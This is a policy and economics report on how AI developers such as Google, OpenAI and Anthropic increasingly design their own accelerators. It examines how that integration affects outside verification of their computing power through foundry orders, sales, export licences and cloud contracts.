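# Vertical Integration of AI Developers and Chip Designers, and Its Effect on Oversight

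## How AI chips reach a model developer, and who can check them on the way

A firm is vertically integrated when it controls two successive stages of production, as when a carmaker runs its own steelworks. In artificial intelligence, the two stages are chip design and model training. Model developers, the companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, increasingly design their own chips, and companies that sell chips increasingly build models.

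Vertical integration matters to governments for more than its effect on chip prices, because much of what they know about AI development, or propose to find out, passes through deals between separate firms. For example, a seller has an invoice, an exporter needs a licence, and a cloud company knows whom it rents to. If both sides of a deal belong to one firm, some of that information may stay inside it. Governments may get other information from sources that don't depend on these deals, in which case integration changes little. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the route a chip takes to the developer.

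### From a design to a data centre

AI chips, or accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Merchant chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), are on sale to any buyer. Custom accelerators, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), are designed or commissioned by a company mainly for its own use. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* similarly distinguishes "fabless" companies such as Nvidia, which design chips for sale and leave the manufacturing to others, from "systems companies", which do the same for chips that go into their own products and services. It also notes reports that Google wants to offer its TPUs to other cloud companies, which would blur this distinction.

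Design takes thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimates of how long it takes vary, and they cover different spans. In Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026), the analyst Stacy Rasgon said a company starting now would wait three years for actual silicon. OpenAI (2026) reported that its first chip took nine months to reach "tape-out", when the finished design goes to the factory, with its own AI models speeding up parts of the work.

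A model developer usually relies on a design partner to turn its chip plan into a product that a factory can make. Broadcom has long done this for Google, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's chip team, according to the *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. For OpenAI's chip, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation and networking, and Celestica handled the boards and racks.

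The next company in the chain is the foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. For accelerators, this is nearly always TSMC, in Taiwan. It prints circuits onto 12-inch silicon discs called wafers, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and cuts each wafer into dozens of usable dies. Epoch AI estimates the price of a 3-nanometre-generation wafer at about $20,000.

A bare die lacks the fast memory that AI work needs. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this high-bandwidth memory in stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 it accounted for about two-thirds of an accelerator's component cost. TSMC then packages the chip by placing the die and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose dense wiring carries data between them at full speed. In Epoch AI's model, the wafer leaves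 the foundry about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. The manufacturers therefore have records of a chip at least two months before its buyer does.

The vendor of a merchant chip sells it, often to a company that builds servers, and records the revenue. A company that has a custom accelerator made for its own use instead pays its design partner and suppliers and takes delivery of the chip.

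Either way, the chip must then be installed in a data centre, which can take weeks or months. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and at "within weeks" late that year. Because of this delay, the number of chips sold overstates the number running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an Nvidia GPU used as a common unit) by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million would have been running with a one-quarter delay, and about 12 million with a two-quarter delay.

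The last step is use, and the developer that uses a chip may not own it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of companies that own enormous fleets of chips. A developer can also design its own chip and still rent the data centres where the chip runs. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chip would first go into commercial use at Microsoft and other partners. Anthropic rents accelerators that Amazon and Google designed.

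### Training and inference

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Training computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but models produce a great many answers. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training.

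The distinction between training and inference matters for integration because a custom accelerator can suit one and not the other. OpenAI built its first chip for inference and still relies on Nvidia, especially for training, although it is considering its own training chips too. As long as a developer divides its work this way, the new chip doesn't weaken a check on training runs that depends on sales of merchant chips, but it does weaken a check on the developer's total computing power.

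### Degrees of vertical integration

Economists call two stages of production vertically integrated when one firm controls both and transfers within the firm replace trade with outsiders. A firm can meet each condition partly or fully.

In the loosest arrangement, a developer buys chips or rents them by the hour. A long-term contract, such as Oracle's $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, binds the two sides more closely. An equity stake gives the supplier a financial interest in its customer's success. When Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner. In co-design, the developer and a chip company develop the chip together. With full in-house design, the developer's own engineers do all the design work, but the developer still owns no foundry. Axios wrote in July 2026 that a custom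 chip can reduce dependence on Nvidia but not on the handful of companies able to manufacture it.

Contracts can have many of the same effects as ownership. According to the OECD, Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, a buyer of its chips, and must buy through 2032 any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. Nvidia therefore bears part of the risk of CoreWeave's business, although the two companies have not merged.

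The independence that helps oversight can be lost in two stages. In an arm's-length transaction, the developer and the chip designer are independent firms, each with its own records and interests. When one owns a stake in the other, or they sign a long contract, both still keep records but have less reason to contradict each other. When the developer designs its own chips, the second set of records can disappear. A regulator who looks only for mergers would miss the stakes and contracts, and might well miss in-house design too, since a developer can hire chip engineers without acquiring another company.

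### Why computing power became a handle for policy

Governments have largely chosen to monitor AI chips rather than the data, algorithms or people that also go into an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) gives the fullest explanation of why, based on four properties.

Computing power is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling and networking, and it fills an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection. However, according to the same paper, a data centre can be hidden underground or inside another plant, and a photograph of its roof doesn't show which model is running there. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has since traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to an owning company but has identified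 the facilities housing only 15%. Epoch AI covered only large sites and used only public sources, so a government with legal powers should do better.

Access to AI chips can be denied. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, but only one user can use a chip at a time, and whoever has possession of the chip can cut its power or network connection. A cloud provider can therefore cut off a developer that rents its chips, but not one that owns its data centres.

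Computing power can be measured because chips have published speeds and can be counted. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on this. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and owners to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the second threshold would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the first. Real runs take longer, but the calculation shows how one can estimate what an owner could train by counting its chips.

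Finally, supply is concentrated. In 2024, one company made most of the advanced chips, one made the lithography machines, three dominated cloud computing, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Custom accelerators bypass Nvidia but leave manufacturing just as concentrated. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still found a single dominant packager, three memory makers and one supplier of lithography machines.

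Sastry and colleagues wrote before developers had learned to get much better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) pointed out that a model trained below a legal threshold might therefore match one above it if its owner used enough computation on inference, although many of the techniques then in use stopped helping beyond some point. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that thresholds on training computation remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own. Inference scaling is a serious objection to measuring a model's danger by the FLOP count of its training run, but a much weaker objection to tracking who has the chips, because inference on that scale needs chips too.

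### Where an outsider can check

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and adds that developers' self-reports do not replace external oversight. A verification point is a place in the supply chain where someone outside the model developer can check a fact about the developer's computing. The chain has five main verification points.

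| Verification point | What an outsider could learn | Who else has a record: merchant chip | Who else has a record: developer's own chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry order | How many chips are in production | Foundry, memory makers, chip vendor | Foundry, memory makers, usually a design partner |
| Sale | Who bought how many | Chip vendor | Design partner, if it supplies the finished chip |
| Export licence | Which country and which user receive the chips | Chip vendor, as exporter | Possibly nobody but the licensing office |
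| The chip's own features | Where a chip is, or how its user employs it | Chip vendor, if it built such features in | Possibly nobody |
| Cloud contract | Who rents computing power, and how much | Cloud provider, if the developer rents | Cloud provider, if the developer rents |

Proposals rely on some of these points more than others. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven included a registry of chip locations and six included tracking of chip production, but only two included customer checks by computing providers. They assessed only technical feasibility, not commercial frictions. Some of the points also exist mostly as plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for mechanisms on the chip itself, with no working prototypes.

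At the foundry, a developer's own chip may be easier to follow than one from Nvidia, although the table might suggest that it is always harder. A wafer that TSMC makes for Nvidia could go to any of Nvidia's customers, whereas a wafer for a custom accelerator is mostly for one company's use. Orders for memory and packaging are a better indicator of AI chip production than orders for wafers, because the wafers also go into phones and computers. The four leading American designers of AI chips took only about 11% of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, but nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

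A check at any of the five points can rely on a second firm's records, such as an invoice or customer file, which the developer cannot alter without that firm's help. It can also rely on evidence that no counterparty has to vouch for, such as the power a building consumes or a signed message from a chip whose secret key the developer cannot reach. Integration directly threatens the first kind of evidence, but it threatens the second only if the developer controls the instrument that produces it. For each check, it therefore matters whether it needs two independent firms to work.

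## Who designs and who buys AI chips today

Most large American model developers have now at least designed their own accelerator, but far fewer run their models on one. Only Google trains its leading models mainly on chips it designed. Amazon has produced many accelerators, but their largest user is probably Anthropic, a separate company. Microsoft and Meta have small numbers of their own accelerators. In August 2026, OpenAI had only engineering samples of its first chip, and Anthropic was still putting together a chip team.

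### Google

Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes this lead to Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts those TPUs at 3.73 million H100-equivalents and Google's Nvidia chips at 1.23 million, based on the chips' published speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google has gone further with its own chips than any other company, but TPUs supply only about three-quarters of its computing power, and the rest comes from Nvidia chips.

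Much of this fleet serves outside customers. Alphabet, Google's parent, said that about half of its machine-learning computing in 2025 served Google Cloud. That half includes both chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic and business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. Epoch AI's central guess is that Google DeepMind had the use of 46% of the chips in operation, with a plausible range of a third to two-thirds.

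Google has also started selling TPUs outright. In September 2026 Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, listed three ways the company makes money from them, as reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Customers can rent TPUs in Google's cloud, buy whole TPU systems for their own data centres (as Anthropic has), or go through a cloud company that Google runs jointly with the investment firm Blackstone.

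Google's TPU sales are small so far. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* reports that Google's management expects the vast majority of the revenue from existing agreements to arrive in 2027. The Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak expects Google to sell only 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs between July and December 2026, but forecasts 3.2 gigawatts for 2027 and another 4.2 for the year after. The industry often measures computing capacity by the electricity it draws. The 2027 forecast alone is more than one and a half times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, which was about 1.9 gigawatts.

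For oversight, these sales run against the general trend because they create an additional record. When Google installs a TPU for its own use, the manufacturers and Broadcom, its design partner in a collaboration that now runs to 2031, have records of the chip. When it sells one to Anthropic, there is also an invoice between two companies that compete in AI models.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

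Amazon designs Trainium accelerators and rents them out through its cloud business. Early in 2026, Amazon reported that it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic was training its Claude models on more than 500,000 of them in a cluster called Project Rainier. Trainium2 also handled most of the inference on Bedrock, the service through which more than 100,000 companies use AI models on Amazon's cloud. Epoch AI calculates that if Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity.

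Amazon is therefore integrated across chip design and cloud computing, and it also builds models, but the developer that relies most on its chips is a customer. Amazon has invested in that customer, so the two hardly deal at arm's length, but they have a contract and keep separate accounts.

Amazon's chip revenue grew from an annual rate of a little over $10 billion early in 2026, for Trainium and its general-purpose Graviton processors together, to more than $25 billion by mid-year. By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to using several gigawatts of Trainium capacity over several years.

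Microsoft's programme is younger. It announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023 and its second, Maia 200, in January 2026. Microsoft optimised Maia 200 for inference, and TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide and not a strong source, lists Marvell as the design partner. Microsoft intended Maia 200 to run several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. IEEE ComSoc mentions reports that Anthropic was negotiating to rent Maia servers.

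Meta calls its chips MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. In March 2026 it announced four, due about six months apart. Meta and Broadcom develop them together under an agreement that lasts through 2029, and TSMC makes them. Despite the name, the chips are mostly for work other than training large language models. The MTIA 300, which went into production in mid-2026, trains the systems that rank posts and advertisements. The MTIA 400 is for both that kind of work and generative AI, and the MTIA 450 and 500 are for generative inference. Meta doesn't plan mass deployment of the 500 until late 2027.

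It is unclear how many chips Meta's and Microsoft's in-house programmes have produced. IEEE ComSoc describes both programmes as having reached volume production in 2025 and 2026. But Epoch AI leaves them out of its count of the world's AI chips, on the grounds that Meta and Microsoft produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes both programmes as "not getting off the ground". These accounts are compatible if "volume production" means tens of thousands of chips, which is few compared with the Nvidia and AMD chips that Meta alone owned at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s.

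### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI and Broadcom announced their chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. In October 2025, when work on the chip was already far along, the two companies had agreed to develop and deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators, roughly five times OpenAI's total computing capacity at the end of that year. Axios reported that OpenAI did the core design itself.

The widely cited figure of nine months from design to tape-out for OpenAI's first chip somewhat understates the time it took. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to the tape-out in November 2025. Both figures are very fast for a first chip.

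OpenAI published few specifications when it announced Jalapeño in June, but gave more in August at Hot Chips, an industry conference. The chip has a single large compute die, which TSMC makes on a 3-nanometre process, and uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. According to Shan and colleagues, the revised version then in production performs 13.4 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic and draws 700 watts. One compute die of Nvidia's Rubin, the chip it will compete with, performs 17.5 quadrillion and draws between 900 and 1,150 watts. Jalapeño's speed per watt is therefore about the same as Rubin's or somewhat better. Its advantage in OpenAI's published tests comes more from how quickly it moves data between memory and processor, which matters a great deal when a model is answering questions.

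In those tests, Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that SemiAnalysis had been able to test, on several openly available models. OpenAI supplied the numbers, although the analysts watched some of the runs in its laboratory. The tests used single questions and answers rather than the long, many-step tasks that AI agents now perform. So OpenAI probably has a good inference chip, but the tests don't show how good it will be in daily use.

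OpenAI's Jalapeño chip can run other developers' models. Shan and colleagues watched it run models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, and they reject the description, often found in press coverage, of Jalapeño as a chip for OpenAI's models only. Nothing in the design would stop OpenAI from selling the chip, but the company doesn't intend to. Richard Ho, its head of hardware, said in Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) that OpenAI's own need is too great.

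On the available evidence, Jalapeño will handle little of OpenAI's computing in 2026. In June, Broadcom's chief executive spoke of gigawatt-scale data centres beginning in 2026, but by late August OpenAI expected only "a limited number" of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of the year and more in 2027. Shan and colleagues then found only engineering samples, with production due to rise gradually through 2027 and most of the output scheduled for the end of that year. A second generation is well into development, and OpenAI has begun to plan a third.

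OpenAI may not own all the chips. The Decoder reported that Microsoft would buy 40% of them, presumably to run OpenAI's models in its own data centres. If that happens, some of the chips OpenAI designs will still be sold to another company, and Microsoft will know how many it received.

TSMC still manufactures Jalapeño, and the only hardware arrangement OpenAI has publicly confirmed with Samsung is a letter of intent about memory. Samsung and SK Hynix signed such letters in October 2025 to supply Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026) relayed a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung would provide up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4 for OpenAI's first chip in the second half of 2026. Then on 9 September the head of OpenAI's Korean office spoke of "joint production and research" with Samsung on next-generation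 chips, which sounded like an order for Samsung's foundry. Yang reports in *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* that a day later the office said the remark referred to the existing relationship and that it had "nothing new to announce".

Meanwhile, OpenAI still buys from several chip suppliers. It ran mostly on Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, has committed to using Amazon's Trainium, and also names AMD as a supplier. Even for inference, Jalapeño won't replace all of these chips soon. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points out that business customers build products around a specific model and expect it to stay available for years, so OpenAI has reason to keep existing models on their current hardware and put new or heavily used ones on Jalapeño.

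### Anthropic

Anthropic confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it was building a team to design its own chip. It plans to design the chip together with its future models, so that the amount of memory, for example, matches what those models need. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) adds that the company was looking for chip designers and for specialists in verification, which means checking that a design will behave as intended before it is manufactured. A job advertisement described simulations in which Claude would learn to do some of this checking. The reporter is guessing that the chip will be for inference, and any delivery date is also a guess. Samsung's role as manufacturer is based only on a press report.

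Until that chip exists, Anthropic runs on an unusually wide range of other companies' designs. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with Trainium2 using about half of the electricity and Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs using the rest. In 2026 Anthropic added computing from CoreWeave and from SpaceX, which now owns the model developer xAI. Anthropic thus depends heavily on custom accelerators without being vertically integrated. A count of custom chips would put it next to Google, although all of Anthropic's chips came from separate companies that could tell a regulator about them.

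### SpaceX and Tesla

SpaceX's AI business has relied on Nvidia chips. Tesla, which Elon Musk also runs, designs its own chips, mainly for cars and robots. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to manufacture a coming generation of them. Tesla also had a training computer, Dojo, built around an in-house chip, but Musk broke up the team in August 2025 and announced a revival some months later. Tesla's chip work has not so far given xAI's Grok models a large-scale in-house alternative to Nvidia.

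### China

Huawei is the nearest Chinese equivalent to Google. It designs the Ascend accelerators, uses them in its own cloud and sells them to other companies. It also builds the Pangu models. In May 2025 its researchers described training a Pangu model with 718 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Ascend chips. Epoch AI counts all of Huawei's accelerators as going to Chinese customers.

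Alibaba and Baidu entered chip design as internet companies with large cloud businesses. Alibaba's chip subsidiary is T-Head and Baidu's is Kunlunxin. Baidu announced in April 2025 that it had started up a cluster of 30,000 of its Kunlun chips. In September 2025 The Information reported that both companies had begun to train some models on their own chips, though only smaller models in Alibaba's case, and that both still used Nvidia's chips. Both also supply chips to outside customers, including state-owned telephone companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is reportedly developing an accelerator with Broadcom.

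Chinese developers without a chip programme have to choose between scarce Nvidia chips and domestic ones. The speech-technology company iFlytek has trained its models on Huawei hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek tried to do the same but ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei's chips for inference. A developer that uses Huawei's chips is buying from a competitor, much as Anthropic is when it buys from Google.

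Outsiders have little evidence of how widely Chinese developers use these chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found 213 mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 in open research papers, up from 137 in 2025. AMD's chips had 472 mentions, and Nvidia remained far ahead of all others. However, mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7% while Google was installing and selling more of them than ever, so the index is a poor guide to what large companies run in their own data centres.

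### The programmes compared

The table covers each company's main accelerator. "Supplied to others" includes rental as well as sale, because both give a second company a record.

| Company | Chip | Who designs it | Who makes it | Training or inference | Supplied to others? | Degree of integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google with Broadcom | TSMC | Both | Yes, rented and sold | High: trains its main models on its own chips, but also buys Nvidia |
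| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon with Marvell and Alchip | TSMC | Both | Yes, rented | High in chips and cloud; main user is Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Maia | Microsoft, reportedly with Marvell | TSMC | Mainly inference | Runs OpenAI's models; rental to Anthropic under discussion | Low: few chips so far |
| Meta | MTIA | Meta with Broadcom | TSMC | Ranking systems; later versions mainly inference | No known sales | Low for large language models |
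| OpenAI | Jalapeño | OpenAI with Broadcom | TSMC | Inference | Not for general sale; Microsoft reportedly a buyer | Low until production rises in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Unnamed | Anthropic, team being hired | Undecided; Samsung reported | Not announced | Not applicable | None yet |
| SpaceX (xAI) | None in large-scale use | – | – | – | – | None yet |
| Huawei | Ascend | Huawei | SMIC | Both | Yes, rented and sold | High |
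| Alibaba | T-Head accelerators | Alibaba's subsidiary | Not disclosed | Both | Yes | Partial: also uses Nvidia |
| Baidu | Kunlun | Baidu's subsidiary | Samsung, for the first generation | Both | Yes | Partial: also uses Nvidia |

Google's newest TPU generation comes in two versions. Rallies' *Google Launches TPU 8t, 8i Chips Targeting Nvidia’s $193.7B Data Center Market* describes the TPU 8t as a training chip and the TPU 8i as a chip for inference and AI agents.

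### How much AI computing runs on custom accelerators

Nobody publishes a direct figure for late 2026, but Epoch AI's numbers allow a fair estimate for the end of 2025. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the industry had sold by then, more than 13 million came from Nvidia. Google's TPUs came to 3.73 million. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips each have about 0.66 times the speed of an H100, which makes another 0.92 million. Together:

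(3.73 + 0.92) ÷ 20 ≈ 23%

So a little under a quarter of the world's AI computing power was in custom accelerators. Given Epoch AI's 90% range for TPUs alone, the share could be anywhere from 20% to 27%. Epoch AI has also revised its Trainium figures, and in March 2026 it cut its estimate of Trainium2 production from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Counting older Amazon chips, Maia and MTIA would raise the share a little. It can't be much higher, because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total in Epoch AI's data, and the rest includes chips from AMD and Huawei, which are on general sale.

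The figure describes chips, but oversight depends on the relation between a chip's designer and its user, so it is better to look at the developers. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's AI lab about 1 million, for a total of 5.5 million. Of the four, only Google DeepMind made much use of its own company's chips. If its mix of chips matched that of Google as a whole, about 1.2 million of the 5.5 million, or 21%, were in-house. If it used only TPUs, the share was 29%.

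Including Anthropic's Trainium2 chips would raise the share of all custom accelerators by about 10 percentage points, and including its rented TPUs would raise it further. Both belong in an estimate of how far the industry has moved away from Nvidia, but not in an estimate of how much computing outside parties can no longer observe.

Judged by the chips they use, Google and Huawei are integrated, Alibaba and Baidu are partly so, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX still get nearly all their computing from chips designed by others. Several of the newer in-house chips also can't replace bought ones in training, the stage to which most existing legal thresholds apply. Some accounts make integration look further along. IEEE ComSoc counts five of six major AI companies as controlling at least two of the three critical inputs (chips, power and models), up from only Google in 2021, but it credits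 a company with chips whether it has millions of accelerators in service or only laboratory samples.

Custom accelerators will probably gain share in 2027, when both Jalapeño and the TPUs that Google sells should arrive in quantity. Jalapeño will reduce the part of OpenAI's computing that an outside chip vendor can vouch for, but Google will be able to vouch for the TPUs it sells to other developers.

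## Why developers and chip makers integrate

Several companies will sell or rent OpenAI and Anthropic the chips they need to train models, so neither has to design its own. Economists have various explanations for why a firm makes something it could buy. For AI chips, these point mostly to Nvidia's high margins, scarce supply and the gains from designing a chip and a model together. Keeping secrets from competitors is probably another reason. There is very little evidence that American developers design chips to escape oversight, although in China government controls have clearly pushed companies towards domestic chips.

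### The cost of using a market

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, then negotiate and sign a contract for each deal. Longer contracts mean fewer to sign, but the further ahead a contract reaches, the less the buyer can specify what it will want. The contract then sets only limits, and the buyer decides the details later. Coase saw this power to direct others' work within agreed limits as the defining feature of a firm.

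A firm grows until arranging one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Larger firms are harder to manage, and a supplier may be better at its own work. Coase concluded that a buyer should take over a supplier's work only if the extra cost of doing it in-house is no more than the cost of the market deal it avoids.

This theory explains little about the move away from Nvidia. A GPU has a published specification, and Coase thought that vague contracts mattered less for goods than for services, because a buyer and seller of goods can state the main terms in advance. Designing a chip for one developer is closer to a service. OpenAI began hiring its chip team in mid-2024 for a chip that will arrive in quantity in 2027, and it could not have specified in 2024 what its models would need three years later.

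Coase's rule explains why developers stop short of building their own chip factories. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on know-how that is hard to copy, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out. Developers could not save enough on contracts with TSMC to justify building one.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Oliver Williamson described a risk that firms also face after they sign a contract. Some investments, such as a tool that fits only one customer's product, are worth much less outside one business relationship. Once a firm has made such an investment, its partner can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. Firms that expect hold-up invest too little, and integration is one way to prevent this.

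Nvidia's high prices mostly reflect ordinary market power rather than hold-up. Developers have written a lot of software for its chips and would find it costly to switch, but Nvidia sells the same chips to everyone and charges everyone a high price. The risk of hold-up is greater with a custom chip, and the supplier faces it too. If OpenAI withdrew, Broadcom could not sell OpenAI's design to another customer. The two companies addressed this risk with a 10-gigawatt agreement rather than a merger, so hold-up can explain why companies sign a long contract without explaining why one would own the other.

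Integration can also create the hold-up problem it is meant to solve. *Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2015) models two competing producers that invest first and then need a supplier's support. A supplier that belongs to one of them gains from putting the other at its mercy. Anthropic is in roughly this position because it runs partly on chips from Google, which also develops competing models. Google has so far been a willing supplier, but one company's integration can still give its competitors a reason to integrate.

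### Who owns the chip design and who invests in it

In a 1986 paper, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart started from the same danger but were less favourable to integration. Their argument applies when a developer and a chip designer must each invest before they know how they will split the proceeds, and no court could verify how much effort either made. If they fall out, whoever owns the assets keeps them. The owner can therefore bargain for a larger share and has more reason to invest, while the other side has less. In Williamson's theory integration protects both sides' investments, but in Grossman and Hart's it encourages one side's investment at the expense of the other's, so it is worthwhile only if the owner's investment matters more.

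Acemoglu, Griffith and colleagues (2010), in *Vertical Integration and Technology*, turned this into a model they could test. With simplified symbols, a producer and its supplier together create output worth

F = φx(pe + sf + 1) + (1 − φ)(pe + 1)

Here *e* is the producer's investment and *f* is the supplier's, while *p* and *s* measure how much each investment adds. The supplier's share of the producer's inputs is φ, and *x* is 1 if the supplier delivers a customized input and 0 if it doesn't. Without that input, the first term is zero, so a producer with a larger φ loses more. In the model, producers take over suppliers more often when *p* is large and less often when *s* is large, and a larger φ strengthens both effects.

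Acemoglu and colleagues studied 46,392 British manufacturing firms between 1996 and 2001, and 3,840 pairs of industries in which one supplies the other. For each of almost three million combinations of firm and industry pair, they recorded whether the firm owned a plant in the supplying industry. It did in only 0.9% of combinations. The researchers measured how much technology mattered in an industry by its research spending as a share of value added.

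The results were in the directions the model implied. An increase of one standard deviation in the producing industry's research spending was associated with an estimated 0.2 percentage points more integration, a large difference given the 0.9% average. The same increase in the supplying industry was associated with slightly under 0.1 points less. When an input's share of the producer's costs was ten percentage points higher, integration was 2 points higher. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and the direct effect of the producer's research was no longer statistically significant when they compared only different activities of the same firm. The overall pattern held in most of their other checks.

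This finding is hard to apply to AI chips because model development and chip design both depend heavily on research, which makes the two effects pull in opposite directions. Both effects should be strong, since chips are the largest cost in an AI data centre. The theory fits the way companies have divided the work. A developer knows best what its models need and takes over the core design, while Broadcom and TSMC, whose skills matter more in later steps, remain independent. But this fit is weak evidence, because nobody has measured *p* and *s* for AI chips. If OpenAI had left all design to Nvidia, an economist could have used the theory to explain that too, by pointing to Nvidia's superior engineering. The British study also counted firms as integrated only if they owned a plant, so it would not have counted OpenAI's chip programme.

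### Two margins on one chip

The price motive is easier to quantify. Suppose a chip company supplies a developer that sells AI services. Each unit of service needs one chip, which costs 20 to make, and the developer's only cost is buying chips. Customers buy Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q.

If one firm does everything, its profit is (100 − Q − 20) × Q. This is highest at Q = 40, so the firm charges 60 and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600.

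Now suppose the two are separate monopolists and the chip company charges *w* per chip. The developer's profit is (100 − Q − *w*) × Q, so it buys (100 − *w*)/2 chips. The chip company anticipates this and maximizes its own profit, (*w* − 20) × (100 − *w*)/2, by setting *w* = 60. The developer then buys only 20 chips and charges its customers 80.

| | One firm | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip | Internal | 60 |
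| Units sold | 40 | 20 |
| Price to customers | 60 | 80 |
| Chip company's profit | – | 800 |
| Developer's profit | – | 400 |
| Total profit | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Customers' gain | 800 | 200 |

Customers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. Customers and firms together gain less with two firms than with one, because each firm adds its margin without counting the sales the other loses.

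In this example a contract would work as well as a merger. The chip company could sell chips at cost, for 20 each, and charge a fixed fee of between 800 and 1,200. The developer would then buy 40 chips, and both firms would earn at least as much as before. Choné, Linnemer and Vergé show in *Double marginalization and vertical integration* that such contracts don't remove the double margin when the buyer doesn't know the supplier's costs. Integration does remove it, but also biases the firm against outside suppliers when it decides whether to make or buy.

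Nvidia's gross margin is higher than the 67% in the example, where the chip company keeps 40 of every 60 it charges. A sample report in *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on automated financial research, puts it at 74.9% for the first quarter of Nvidia's 2027 financial year. A developer that designs its own chip can't keep all of that margin, because it has to pay its own engineers, its design partner and the memory makers.

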